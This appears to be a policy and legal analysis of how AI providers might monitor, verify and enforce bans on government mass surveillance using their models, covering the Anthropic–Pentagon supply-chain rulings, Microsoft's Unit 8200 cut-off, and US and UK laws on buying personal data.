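| Tool | What it reveals | Who learns it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifier | That a particular prompt looks suspicious | Whoever receives the alerts | The data's source and the user's purpose |
| Privacy-preserving summary | Broad types of work and how common they are | The provider | Rare requests |
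| Tamper-evident log | Whether anyone has altered the record of use | The third party, and an auditor if there is a dispute | Anything the operator never logged |
| Record of data origin | Who supplied a dataset and how they describe it | The system's operator and auditors | False descriptions, and data without a record |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a computer loaded | The provider or an auditor | What the user asked and why |

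A model produces a privacy-preserving summary by grouping conversations by topic and removing names and other details. The provider sees only groups above a minimum size. It might learn that several thousand requests involved predicting people's political activity, without seeing who asked or whom they asked about. The minimum size protects users' privacy, but it would also hide a single request that covered a whole city. An agency might object even to the provider seeing the topics, since GSA's new contract clause restricts records that support inferences about the agency's nonpublic work.

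A tamper-evident log uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The computer calculates the fingerprint of each log entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

where *e*ₙ is the newest entry, *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. If someone changes or deletes an old entry, every later fingerprint comes out differently. The operator sends the newest fingerprint to a third party at regular intervals, so it cannot quietly rewrite the log and recalculate the chain. The third party never needs to hold the prompts. If a dispute arises, an auditor with the right clearance can open the log and repeat the calculation.

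Records of data origin help identify where a file came from when it arrives without a stated source. The company that collects a dataset attaches a signed statement of where the data came from and what the people in it agreed to, and each later company adds its own. A system could then refuse any large file of personal data that has no such record. A digital signature proves who made a statement, but not that it is true. Signatures would not have improved the vague answers that Gravy Analytics accepted from its suppliers. The system also cannot force a user to attach a record to text pasted into a prompt.

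Hardware attestation can show what software a computer is running. As the computer starts, a secure part of its hardware takes fingerprints of the software it loads and signs them with a key that the manufacturer built in. A provider or auditor then compares these fingerprints with those of approved software. This could confirm that an agency's computer was running the provider's model with an approved classifier and log. Attestation is weaker against someone who can physically tamper with the machine, as the agency or its host could on a closed network, where they control it.

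Combining these tools could narrow the gap the court found in Claude Gov. Attestation would show that the monitor and the log were running, and the chain of fingerprints would show that nobody had edited the log afterwards. An inspector with a security clearance, from outside the office that uses the model, could read the risk scores, open the most suspicious entries, and tell Anthropic only whether anyone had broken its terms. Getting the Pentagon's consent is a bigger obstacle than the technology, because the department has rejected the restriction the inspector would be checking.

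### Ten million queries

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements of any provider's system. Suppose customers send a model 10 million queries, of which 100 are prohibited. A classifier catches 95% of the prohibited queries and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

100 × 0.95 = 95 prohibited queries caught

9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. The provider gets so many false alarms for the same statistical reason that watchlists fill with innocent people.

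Reviewing every alarm for five minutes would take about 8,300 hours. Four or five people could keep up if the queries arrived over a year, but the provider would need more than 1,000 reviewers if they arrived in one day. On a classified network, every reviewer would also need a clearance, and the agency would have to let them read about 100,000 legitimate queries to find 95 prohibited ones.

The provider could raise the classifier's threshold for flagging a query. If the classifier then caught only half of the prohibited queries but wrongly flagged just one in 10,000 permitted ones, it would produce 50 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. That might well be worthwhile, because finding one or two prohibited queries is enough for the provider to start questioning the customer.

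Reviewing whole accounts would help more. Suppose the 10 million queries come from 10,000 accounts that send 1,000 each, and one contractor's account sent all 100 prohibited queries. With the original classifier, an ordinary account would have about 10 false alarms, and rarely would any of them have more than 25 by chance. The contractor's account would have about 104 alarms, 95 of them real and 9 of them false alarms from its other 900 queries. Reviewers could start with that account and ignore almost all the others.

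In practice, false alarms are not spread so evenly. A fraud team or a delivery firm handles names and addresses all day, so a classifier might flag 10% of its queries, and its account would have about 100 alarms too. If there were 50 such accounts, reviewers would have 51 to look into. That is still far less work than checking 100,000 separate queries, and they could clear many of the 50 by finding out what the customer does.

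The method fails if the provider cannot tell an integrator's customers apart. An integrator that sent a million queries through one account would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Chance would typically move that number up or down by about 100, so the contractor's 95 real alarms would be impossible to spot in the total. A provider should therefore require integrators to label every query with a stable code for the end customer. The code need not name the customer, so it could work even where the name is classified.

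The researcher on Windows on Theory argued that safeguards against mass surveillance do not have to be perfect, because it happens on such a large scale. The arithmetic supports this when a model reads each person's file separately. Ranking two million phone owners would take two million prompts, and even a poor classifier that caught 1% of them would raise 20,000 alarms. But if the classifier fails to recognize one phone history as personal data, it may miss all two million for the same reason. A contractor might also send only a handful of prompts if it used the model just to write a ranking program.

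### Disclosures, insiders and reporters

A provider that cannot see prompts has to rely on documents and people to detect a prohibited use. An audit right in the contract is the most direct method if the agency will honor it. Public records are less complete.

Vendors' descriptions of their products reveal least about the training data. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a 23-question form that more than 300 US public bodies, mostly state and local, use to vet AI products. The researchers scored 39 completed forms. Sixteen received the top score for explaining the product's purpose, while 22 received the lowest score for describing its training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some way of measuring performance. Several vendors told the researchers that they saw the form as a chance to stand out from competitors.

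Training data differs from the data a customer later feeds into a product, so these scores don't measure how often vendors hide purchased records. They do suggest that vendors filling in a voluntary form will describe the intended use well but almost everything else poorly. Many of the forms came from companies that sell products such as permit-processing tools and chatbots for residents, and surveillance vendors may disclose even less. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the form as the start of a conversation. A police department could follow up by asking which company's model the product uses and which personal data it can access.

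Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, and they reported more than 3,000 uses for 2025. But the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and national security uses are exempt (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026, *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*). A 2023 audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, also found that some agencies' inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. An inventory can therefore offer a lead on a prohibited use by ICE or another civilian agency, but a missing entry is weak evidence that the agency has no such use, and the Pentagon has no public inventory to check.

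As another source of evidence, Atkinson and O'Bryan looked for traces of AI writing in documents that governments publish. They ran a commercial detector on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources. The detector found almost nothing in documents from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. On average, the detector flagged about 5% of the text in the American documents from that year, and 10% in *Military Review*, a US Army journal.

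The method could not detect the surveillance discussed here, although it is inexpensive and needs nobody's permission. It can show that people who write for an Army journal use a language model, but not which company made the model or whether anyone also uses it on purchased records. It also works only on text that can be examined, and an agency would not publish a list of likely protesters.

Contracts are more informative, when outsiders can get them. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Many pages were heavily redacted, and only one contract in the set reflected OpenAI's deployment on classified networks.

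It can be unclear whether a released contract is the final version. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes one version in which the Pentagon requested an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI replied that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Checking whether a surveillance ban is in force would require the signed contract and every later amendment.

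Insiders can reveal uses that don't appear in documents. The public learned the extent of the National Security Agency's phone-records program from Edward Snowden, a contractor. But US whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegality, waste or abuse through official channels, and an analysis can violate a provider's ban without being illegal. An employee who told the provider about a classified project could face prosecution. There may also be fewer insiders, because a program that once needed hundreds of analysts might need only a few with AI. The researcher on Windows on Theory warned that AI agents doing the work of a bureaucracy would not leak or blow the whistle.

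Reporters have sometimes found prohibited uses that a company's monitoring missed. In 2025, for example, press reports alerted Microsoft that the Israeli military was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. A provider can help reporters by publishing the full text of its ban.

A provider may also hear about a use from a business partner, but following up can be risky. An unnamed Anthropic executive commented on Claude's role in a military operation to a company that supplied the Pentagon with software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about legality, Claude's reliability or something else. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for treating the company as a security risk, and the appeals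 court cited what was apparently the same dispute when it upheld Claude's exclusion. A provider should therefore agree in advance on an official it can ask about such uses, and the contract should state that asking is not a refusal to perform.

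## What a provider can do after a breach

Suppose a provider learns, from an alarm or a reporter, that a contractor used its model to list the people who regularly visit a certain mosque, and that a federal agency received the list. The provider can ask for an explanation, suspend the service, end the contract or sue for damages. These remedies work reasonably well against an ordinary business customer, but each is weaker when the customer is the US government or a company working for it. The government may also penalize the provider for insisting on its ban, as it did Anthropic.

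### Questions and suspensions

Asking the customer about the use is the easiest step and often the right one, because the contractor may have a court order covering everyone on the list. The contract can require customers to answer within a set time and to name the dataset they used. But the provider can demand an answer only from its own customer, usually the integrator, and the agency may not be allowed to answer if the work is classified.

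A provider takes a risk even by asking how its model was used. The question that Michael later held against Anthropic apparently concerned Claude's role in the January 3, 2026, operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the appeals court's opinion, says that Anthropic put press reports into the court record that said it had raised concerns with Palantir. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working."

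A provider that runs the model on its own servers can suspend a contractor's account within minutes. If a copy runs on a closed network, only the host or the integrator can shut it off.

Purchasing rules add a second obstacle. Under standard terms that GSA adopted for commercial software in 2018, a supplier may not suspend or revoke the government's rights on its own unless the contract allows it. A supplier that thinks an agency has broken the license must file a claim and keep performing in the meantime. The usual disputes clause in federal contracts also requires contractors to keep working during a dispute. Prototype agreements, like the one Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, are exempt from most of these rules, so the supplier's rights depend on the agreement's wording. Either way, a provider that wants the right to suspend a government customer has to negotiate it before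 signing.

### Ending the contract

Federal agencies can normally end a contract for their own convenience, but contractors can't. A provider with a direct government contract may therefore have to wait until the term ends and then decline to renew.

A provider can end its agreement with an integrator, but this would also cut off the integrator's other customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong, so the threat is not very believable. A duty to suspend one offending buyer, as in paragraph 7 of the draft clause, is more proportionate, and a provider might actually use it.

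On a closed network, a provider's strongest sanction is probably to stop supplying new versions, because an old model soon falls behind. But the appeals court treated the Pentagon's dependence on new versions as part of the danger, so under this ruling a provider's control over them also counts against it. The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes the model's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," as quoted by Bot Mutiny.

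### Money instead of an order to stop

A provider that sues an integrator or contractor for breach of contract has to show what it lost. The customer paid for every query, so the provider may have lost only some of its reputation. The people under surveillance suffered the harm, but they are not parties to the contract. The parties can agree in advance on a sum for each breach, but US courts will not enforce a sum that works as a penalty. The remedy a provider would want most is an order to stop, which a court can issue against a private company if money would not repair the damage.

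A provider has almost no chance of getting a court to order the government to fulfill a contract. The Tucker Act sends most contract claims against the United States to the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. In *Sharp v. Weinberger* (1986), Antonin Scalia, then an appeals judge, wrote that the D.C. Circuit knew of no case in which a court had ordered the United States to fulfill a contract.

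Even a claim for money generally requires a contract with the government. The Contract Disputes Act defines a "contractor" as a party to a federal contract, so a subcontractor ordinarily has to persuade the prime contractor to bring a claim on its behalf. In the mosque example, the provider would have to ask its own customer, or its customer's customer, to sue the agency that pays that company.

Secrecy can defeat a claim too. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a stealth aircraft the Navy had canceled, the Supreme Court held that when judges cannot examine a defense that appears valid without exposing military secrets, they should leave the parties where they stood when the case began. A provider suing over a classified analysis could easily get the same result.

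Copyright law lets an owner sue an infringer it has no contract with, but courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights, which are calculated by a computer, not written by a person. The provider would also have to show that the contractor infringed its copyright, not just that it broke a promise. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that violating a software license is infringement only if the violated term is a condition of the license and the violation involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. A contractor that sends phone records to a model on the provider's servers does not copy the model, so it is harder to sue than one that installs its own copy.

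Section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code limits the provider's copyright claim if a contractor, subcontractor or anyone else infringed the copyright while acting for the government and with its "authorization or consent". The provider may then sue only the United States, only in the Court of Federal Claims, and only for money. It cannot get an order against the contractor or the agency. The section would not protect a contractor that made the list for a private client or acted without the government's consent.

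Bitmanagement, a German software company, sued the US Navy for copyright infringement. It had no express contract with the Navy because it had sold its 3D viewing software through a reseller. The Navy installed the software on hundreds of thousands of computers without properly using the program that was supposed to track and limit its use. In 2021, the Federal Circuit held that the Navy had broken a condition of an implied license and had therefore infringed the copyright. Bitmanagement sought many millions of dollars, but the trial court awarded it $154,400, based on what the Navy would have paid for its actual use. The Federal Circuit upheld that award in January 2025.

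The case is partly encouraging because a supplier with no direct contract won a claim against the government over a license condition. But the award set a price for a license. A provider that bans surveillance does not want to sell that use at any price, and section 1498 would in effect let the government buy it anyway.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best precedent for cutting off a service that a government uses for surveillance involves a foreign government, Israel. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

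Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring and announced in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After The Guardian's report, it opened a second review. It examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, without reading the customer's files. The records supported parts of the report, such as the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain subscriptions and services, including cloud storage and AI.

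The cut-off was narrow and rather late. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry, including its cybersecurity work. The Guardian's sources said the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Smith's announcement, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. If the sources were right, Microsoft took away some of the unit's tools and put it to the trouble of moving, but did not end the surveillance or get the recordings deleted.

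Microsoft showed that a provider can use billing records to confirm a tip without reading a customer's data. A sudden rise in one office's use might similarly help an AI provider check a report of bulk analysis. Microsoft could act because the services ran on its own computers and because Israel could not use American procurement law against it, the way the Pentagon can against Anthropic.

### What the ban cost Anthropic

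The government penalized Anthropic for refusing to drop a restriction, before any known breach of it. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the boycott by military contractors. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

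Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March. In Washington, a three-judge appeals panel refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war.

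The final rulings came a month apart.

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27 | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of title 10, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticizing the government, which violated the First Amendment | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
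| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, a hearing afterward was enough |
| Result | The judge set aside the designation and blocked the president's ban and the boycott | Claude stays out of the Pentagon's supply chain |

The Pentagon's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only their claim that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government's behavior, because just after the designation an official was still writing to Anthropic about a contract, "we are very close here."

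According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. Both courts can therefore be right about what a supply-chain risk is, but their accounts of why Hegseth acted are much harder to reconcile.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, relied on the wording of the 2018 act. It defines the risk as a danger that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange or control, and "deny", another word in the definition, to mean decline to grant or allow. Under those readings, a company that trains its model to refuse a task is manipulating it to deny a function.

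Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. At the hearing in May, she had told Anthropic's lawyer that she did "not see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her opinion, she read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding words and concluded that the act covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means," as quoted by CCIA. In her view, it did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary misreports her as arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition, probably because a "not" was dropped.

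Henderson's reading fits the words around "manipulate". It also fits the history of the act. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress aimed the act at a different kind of threat. The majority has a fair textual answer, since Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the four verbs and wrote "any person" where it could have written "foreign adversary". But the majority's reading covers an enormous range of ordinary software, because nearly every licensed program blocks some use its maker has not agreed to.

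On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that an American company now gets less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that the request's supporters included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians. The court had not decided by November 20. Morse predicted a rehearing because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

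Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company had a reason to make the harm look large, but the ruling can clearly hurt it well beyond its Pentagon contracts. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Cautious contractors may therefore voluntarily do much of what Lin held that Hegseth could not order.

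The lesson for other providers depends on which court's account of the facts prevails. If the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its public criticism, another provider could keep a similar ban and argue for it privately. If the refusal itself was enough, as the appeals court held, arguing privately would not help.

### Who should set the limits

The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions," and repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. In the March injunction ruling, Lin noted that everyone, including Anthropic, accepted the Pentagon's right to replace Claude with a model available for "all lawful uses". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon, said in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the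 government and decline its business. The two sides disagree about whether a company may sell the government a model and keep some control over how the government uses it.

The Pentagon's supporters say a provider may not enforce its restrictions, at least when the use is lawful and the military depends on the product. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Voters can remove a president and courts can restrain one, but neither chose Anthropic's management. Commanders also need to know that a system will work. Katsas took seriously "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A principle that protects Anthropic's two restrictions would also protect worse ones, such as a rule against using a model to investigate the provider's investors.

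Anthropic's supporters reply that sellers often attach conditions to products, and that a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. The Pentagon used Claude under these restrictions for almost a year and, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, identified no supply-chain risk before March 2, 2026. A developer also knows its model's faults better than its customers do. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and were not meant to second-guess military expertise.

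That argument supports the ban on autonomous weapons better than the ban on surveillance. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is a technical question, and Anthropic is well placed to answer it. Anthropic's main objection to mass surveillance is that the law has fallen behind. Many people share that opinion, but training language models gives a company no special authority on it.

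The Pentagon's argument, "let the law decide," is weakest on surveillance, and especially on purchased data. It is persuasive where a legislature or a court has decided something. But Congress has not set rules for most purchases of Americans' data, and courts have barely considered them, so lawyers for the agency that wants the data usually decide what is lawful. A vendor that objects is therefore hardly overruling a decision by democratic institutions.

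A seller should be free to refuse a use openly and in advance. A right to cut off service during an operation is much harder to defend, and a provider could give it up. The contract could keep the ban, guarantee service during an active operation, and send any alleged breach to an inspector with a security clearance, with consequences only at renewal. The government would know what it was buying, and the provider would have to tolerate some breaches until then. The refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude would remain, so under the majority's reading the Pentagon might still call it a risk.

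Several civil-liberties groups have backed Anthropic in court but don't want people's privacy to depend on the company. The ACLU and CDT argued in their brief that existing law does not adequately protect Americans from AI analysis of bulk data. On this view, Anthropic and the Pentagon are arguing over which powerful organization decides how much privacy people have. The Pentagon can change its policies, and Anthropic's current usage policy allows it to relax its terms for a government customer. The people whose data is analyzed have no say in either decision and generally have no right to sue under these contracts.

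## Laws that would restrict the purchases themselves

A law can bind agencies and data brokers that have never signed a provider's contract. Legislators could ban agencies from buying the records, ban brokers from selling them, or restrict how agencies analyze those they have. Congress has considered versions of all three but has not yet stopped US agencies from buying Americans' data.

### Bans on buying

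In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not take it up. The bill would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies, including state and local police, from paying for many kinds of customer records, such as data that companies collect from people's phones and online accounts. The ban would have applied even if the seller had bought the data from someone else.

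One part of the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which Wyden introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, still uses the name. It would bar federal law enforcement agencies from obtaining personal data about US persons or people in the United States "in exchange for anything of value." Personal data would include any identifier that someone could reasonably link to a person or a household's device, so an advertising ID would normally qualify.

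The ban also covers data derived from a company's records and data that an agency receives along with a paid service. If a contractor bought phone locations and gave the FBI only a list of people who regularly visit a certain mosque, the FBI would still be breaking the law. The FBI also could not accept purchased data from another government body, federal or local, if it could not have bought the data itself, even if it had not requested the purchase.

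The exceptions are fairly narrow. An agency could buy data for a background check with the person's written consent, pay rewards to whistleblowers, and reimburse companies for the cost of obeying legal orders. It could also buy information that people had voluntarily made public, except biometric and location data. Every company that had handled this public data would have to attest to its origin under penalty of perjury, whereas Gravy Analytics' suppliers only had to answer a questionnaire.

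Another exception covers foreign datasets that include some Americans' records, if the agency cannot reasonably filter those records out beforehand. The agency would have to delete any Americans' records it found and design its searches to avoid them. The Defense Intelligence Agency already sorts US phone locations into a separate database, so other agencies may struggle to argue that filtering is impossible.

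Under the bill, state and local police could keep buying data, but they would have to publish what they spent, the types of data and roughly how many people it covered. They could not pass the data to ICE. The bill may not stop police from searching Flock's license plate records for ICE, however. Flock says the records belong to its customers, so ICE could argue that they came from the police and not from a company.

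A separate section would prohibit intelligence agencies from acquiring data on US persons. Federal law enforcement would also need a warrant for location, browsing, search and chatbot records, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lofgren (2026). This would settle much of what the Supreme Court left open in *Chatrie*. The bill's latest action was referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 12, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (2026).

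In 2025, Montana became the first state to bar state and local government bodies from buying sensitive electronic data, including precise locations, to avoid getting a warrant or a court-approved subpoena. They can still get the data with the person's consent. Montana's electronic privacy law treats someone acting on an agency's behalf as part of the government, which should cover many contractors. But a state generally cannot regulate federal agencies directly, so ICE can still buy data on Montanans.

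### The fight over Section 702

A federal purchase ban probably has the best chance of passing as part of a bill to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies compel US communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans. The agencies badly want Congress to renew it, so legislators can make a purchase ban a condition of renewal, even though Section 702 itself does not regulate purchases.

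The FISA surveillance authority lapsed on June 12, 2026. A week earlier, some Republicans who wanted changes had helped block its renewal in the Senate (Roll Call, *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote*, 2026). The House then failed to pass a short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Collection continues because a court had already approved it for a year, and the Brennan Center for Justice calculates that this approval runs until March 17, 2027.

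In November, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. Some members hoped to add it to the annual defense authorization bill, but that was still unsettled on November 18, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). More than 25 civil society groups opposed this plan and asked Congress to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages and to stop agencies from buying data from brokers.

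Congress could easily require a warrant for Section 702 data without restricting purchases, because a warrant rule for that data would not cover a location file that an agency had bought. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress takes over. Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to achieving them. If Congress renews Section 702 for several years without restricting purchases, reformers will lose most of their leverage.

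According to Scott, the advocacy group EPIC has endorsed Wyden's bill and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act, each of which would restrict both purchases and searches.

### Bans on selling

Limits on sellers can stop data from reaching contractors or agencies. The Federal Trade Commission has imposed such limits one company at a time. Its January 2025 order prohibits Gravy Analytics and Venntel from selling, disclosing or using data about visits to sensitive places, such as medical facilities, places of worship and union offices. But the order allows exceptions in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement, and Venntel's business was selling to the public sector.

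The FTC's 2024 order against X-Mode has a similar gap, because it does not count data collected outside the United States as location data if federal agencies use it for national security. Motherboard had reported that X-Mode got location data from the Muslim prayer app described earlier. The orders against Gravy and X-Mode also leave other brokers free to sell what those companies cannot.

Maryland's much broader privacy law bans the sale of sensitive data, including precise location, religion and immigration status, even with the person's consent. In August 2026, privacy advocates asked the state to investigate brokers that they said were breaking the law by selling data to police and federal immigration agencies (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*).

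The advocates' reading is consistent with the ban, which applies regardless of the buyer. Brokers may reply that the law lets companies cooperate with police investigating suspected crimes, but an ongoing subscription to data on everyone's movements is hard to describe as cooperation in an investigation. Only the state can enforce the law, so its effect depends on whether the attorney general takes up the complaint.

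California lets brokers sell data until the person objects. Under the Delete Act of 2023, brokers must register with the state, and residents can use an online platform called DROP to ask all of them at once to delete their data. Two studies suggest that brokers often ignored the older rules, which required people to contact each company separately.

*Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the websites of all 522 registered brokers and found that only 9% published everything the law required about the requests they had received. It also examined how 250 of the brokers handled requests, and found that a consumer could not exercise every right the law grants at 43% of those brokers.

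van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues (2026), in *Let My Data Go*, sent requests to every registered broker in late 2025 under two invented identities. They asked for deletion in one name and an end to sales in the other, and report response rates between 30% and 86%. Since neither person existed, the brokers had nothing to erase. The study therefore measures whether brokers answer, which is easier than finding out whether they delete anything.

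Brokers had to start processing DROP requests on August 1, 2026, and in mid-November van Kempen and colleagues still considered the results unknown. DROP should save people a lot of work, but it may be least effective for location data. Location records usually carry an advertising ID and no name, and entering that ID in DROP is optional. Someone who leaves it out may get a marketing profile deleted while a record of their movements stays on sale. A broker's deletion also doesn't remove copies it has already sold to an agency.

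One California rule could help a model provider check its customers. Since 2026, brokers have had to disclose in their registration whether they sell data to, or share it with, governments, law enforcement or developers of generative AI. But a broker that supplied a company like Near Intelligence, which resold data to government contractors, might truthfully answer that it had no government customers.

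### Limits on analysis

Neither kind of ban does much about data that agencies already have, such as the phone data that Customs and Border Protection kept after it stopped buying more. Legislators would have to restrict what agencies do with that data.

In an April 2026 speech, Wyden told the Senate that he had written to AI companies asking whether agencies could use their products to analyze bulk data on Americans, and that "none of them denied" it (Office of Sen. Wyden, 2026). Their replies do not show that any agency had tried to do so.

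In June 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina proposed an amendment to the House defense authorization bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would bar the Pentagon from spending money on an AI system used for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a police officer conducted it. The ban would also cover surveillance that violates the Privacy Act or the department's privacy directive. The amendment defines "domestic surveillance activities" to include identification, tracking, profiling and predictive analytics, which is a better definition than most providers' contracts contain.

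The amendment's main weakness is its reference to a warrant. The Pentagon maintains that it needs no warrant to buy and analyze commercial data, so its lawyers could conclude that the ban does not apply. The amendment also does not limit the department's authority over "lawful foreign intelligence activities." Deleting the warrant condition and naming purchased data in the text would make the ban much stronger.

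*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a July review of the House and Senate versions of the defense bill, mentions provisions on autonomous weapons, AI procurement and incident reporting, but none on data purchases. Its list was not meant to be complete.

*The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case* (Huddleston, 2026) proposed that agencies get approval, such as a subpoena or warrant, before using certain technologies. Wyden's bill would similarly bar federal law enforcement officers from searching personal data for "particular" people covered by the bill without a suitable court order, those people's consent or a belief that their safety was at risk. This would probably stop an officer from looking up a named activist in an old location file, but it might not stop an officer from using a model to rank everyone in the file, because the officer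 would not be looking for anyone in particular.

The bill's rules for Section 702 data are better suited to AI. They define a query as any use of terms to retrieve information, "whether conducted through manual or automated means". They also require agencies to attribute each automated search to the employee who caused it, so an agency could not blame a search on the software. Congress could extend both rules to purchased data and add that ranking or scoring a whole dataset counts as a search for each person in it.

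Without that addition, counting searches would reveal little about how many people were searched for. The FBI reports that its searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but one instruction to a language model can cover more people than all of those searches combined.

A House intelligence bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), took a milder approach. The version the committee reported in November 2025 included sections on auditing spending on commercial data, quarterly briefings about purchases, and purging incidentally collected data on US persons. Measures like these would help Congress find out what agencies buy but wouldn't stop the purchases.

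### Britain's warrants for bulk data

In the United Kingdom, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ need a warrant to keep and examine bulk datasets, including those they buy. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 applies this rule to datasets about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the intelligence services and unlikely to become so. A file of phone locations for a whole city would qualify. A minister must find that keeping and examining the dataset is necessary and proportionate, and an independent Judicial Commissioner must approve the minister's decision.

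In 2024, the UK Parliament extended the warrant requirement to datasets held on another organization's computers, so an intelligence service may now need a warrant to search a company's database even if it doesn't take a copy. This closes a gap that American privacy law leaves open when an agency subscribes to a broker's database.

The British rules also have gaps. The 2024 requirement applies only if an intelligence service has access that is not generally available, so an ordinary commercial subscription may fall outside it. The Act is also poorly suited to regulating a contractor's finished report, because it covers datasets that the services themselves keep or examine. The bulk dataset rules do not cover ordinary police forces.

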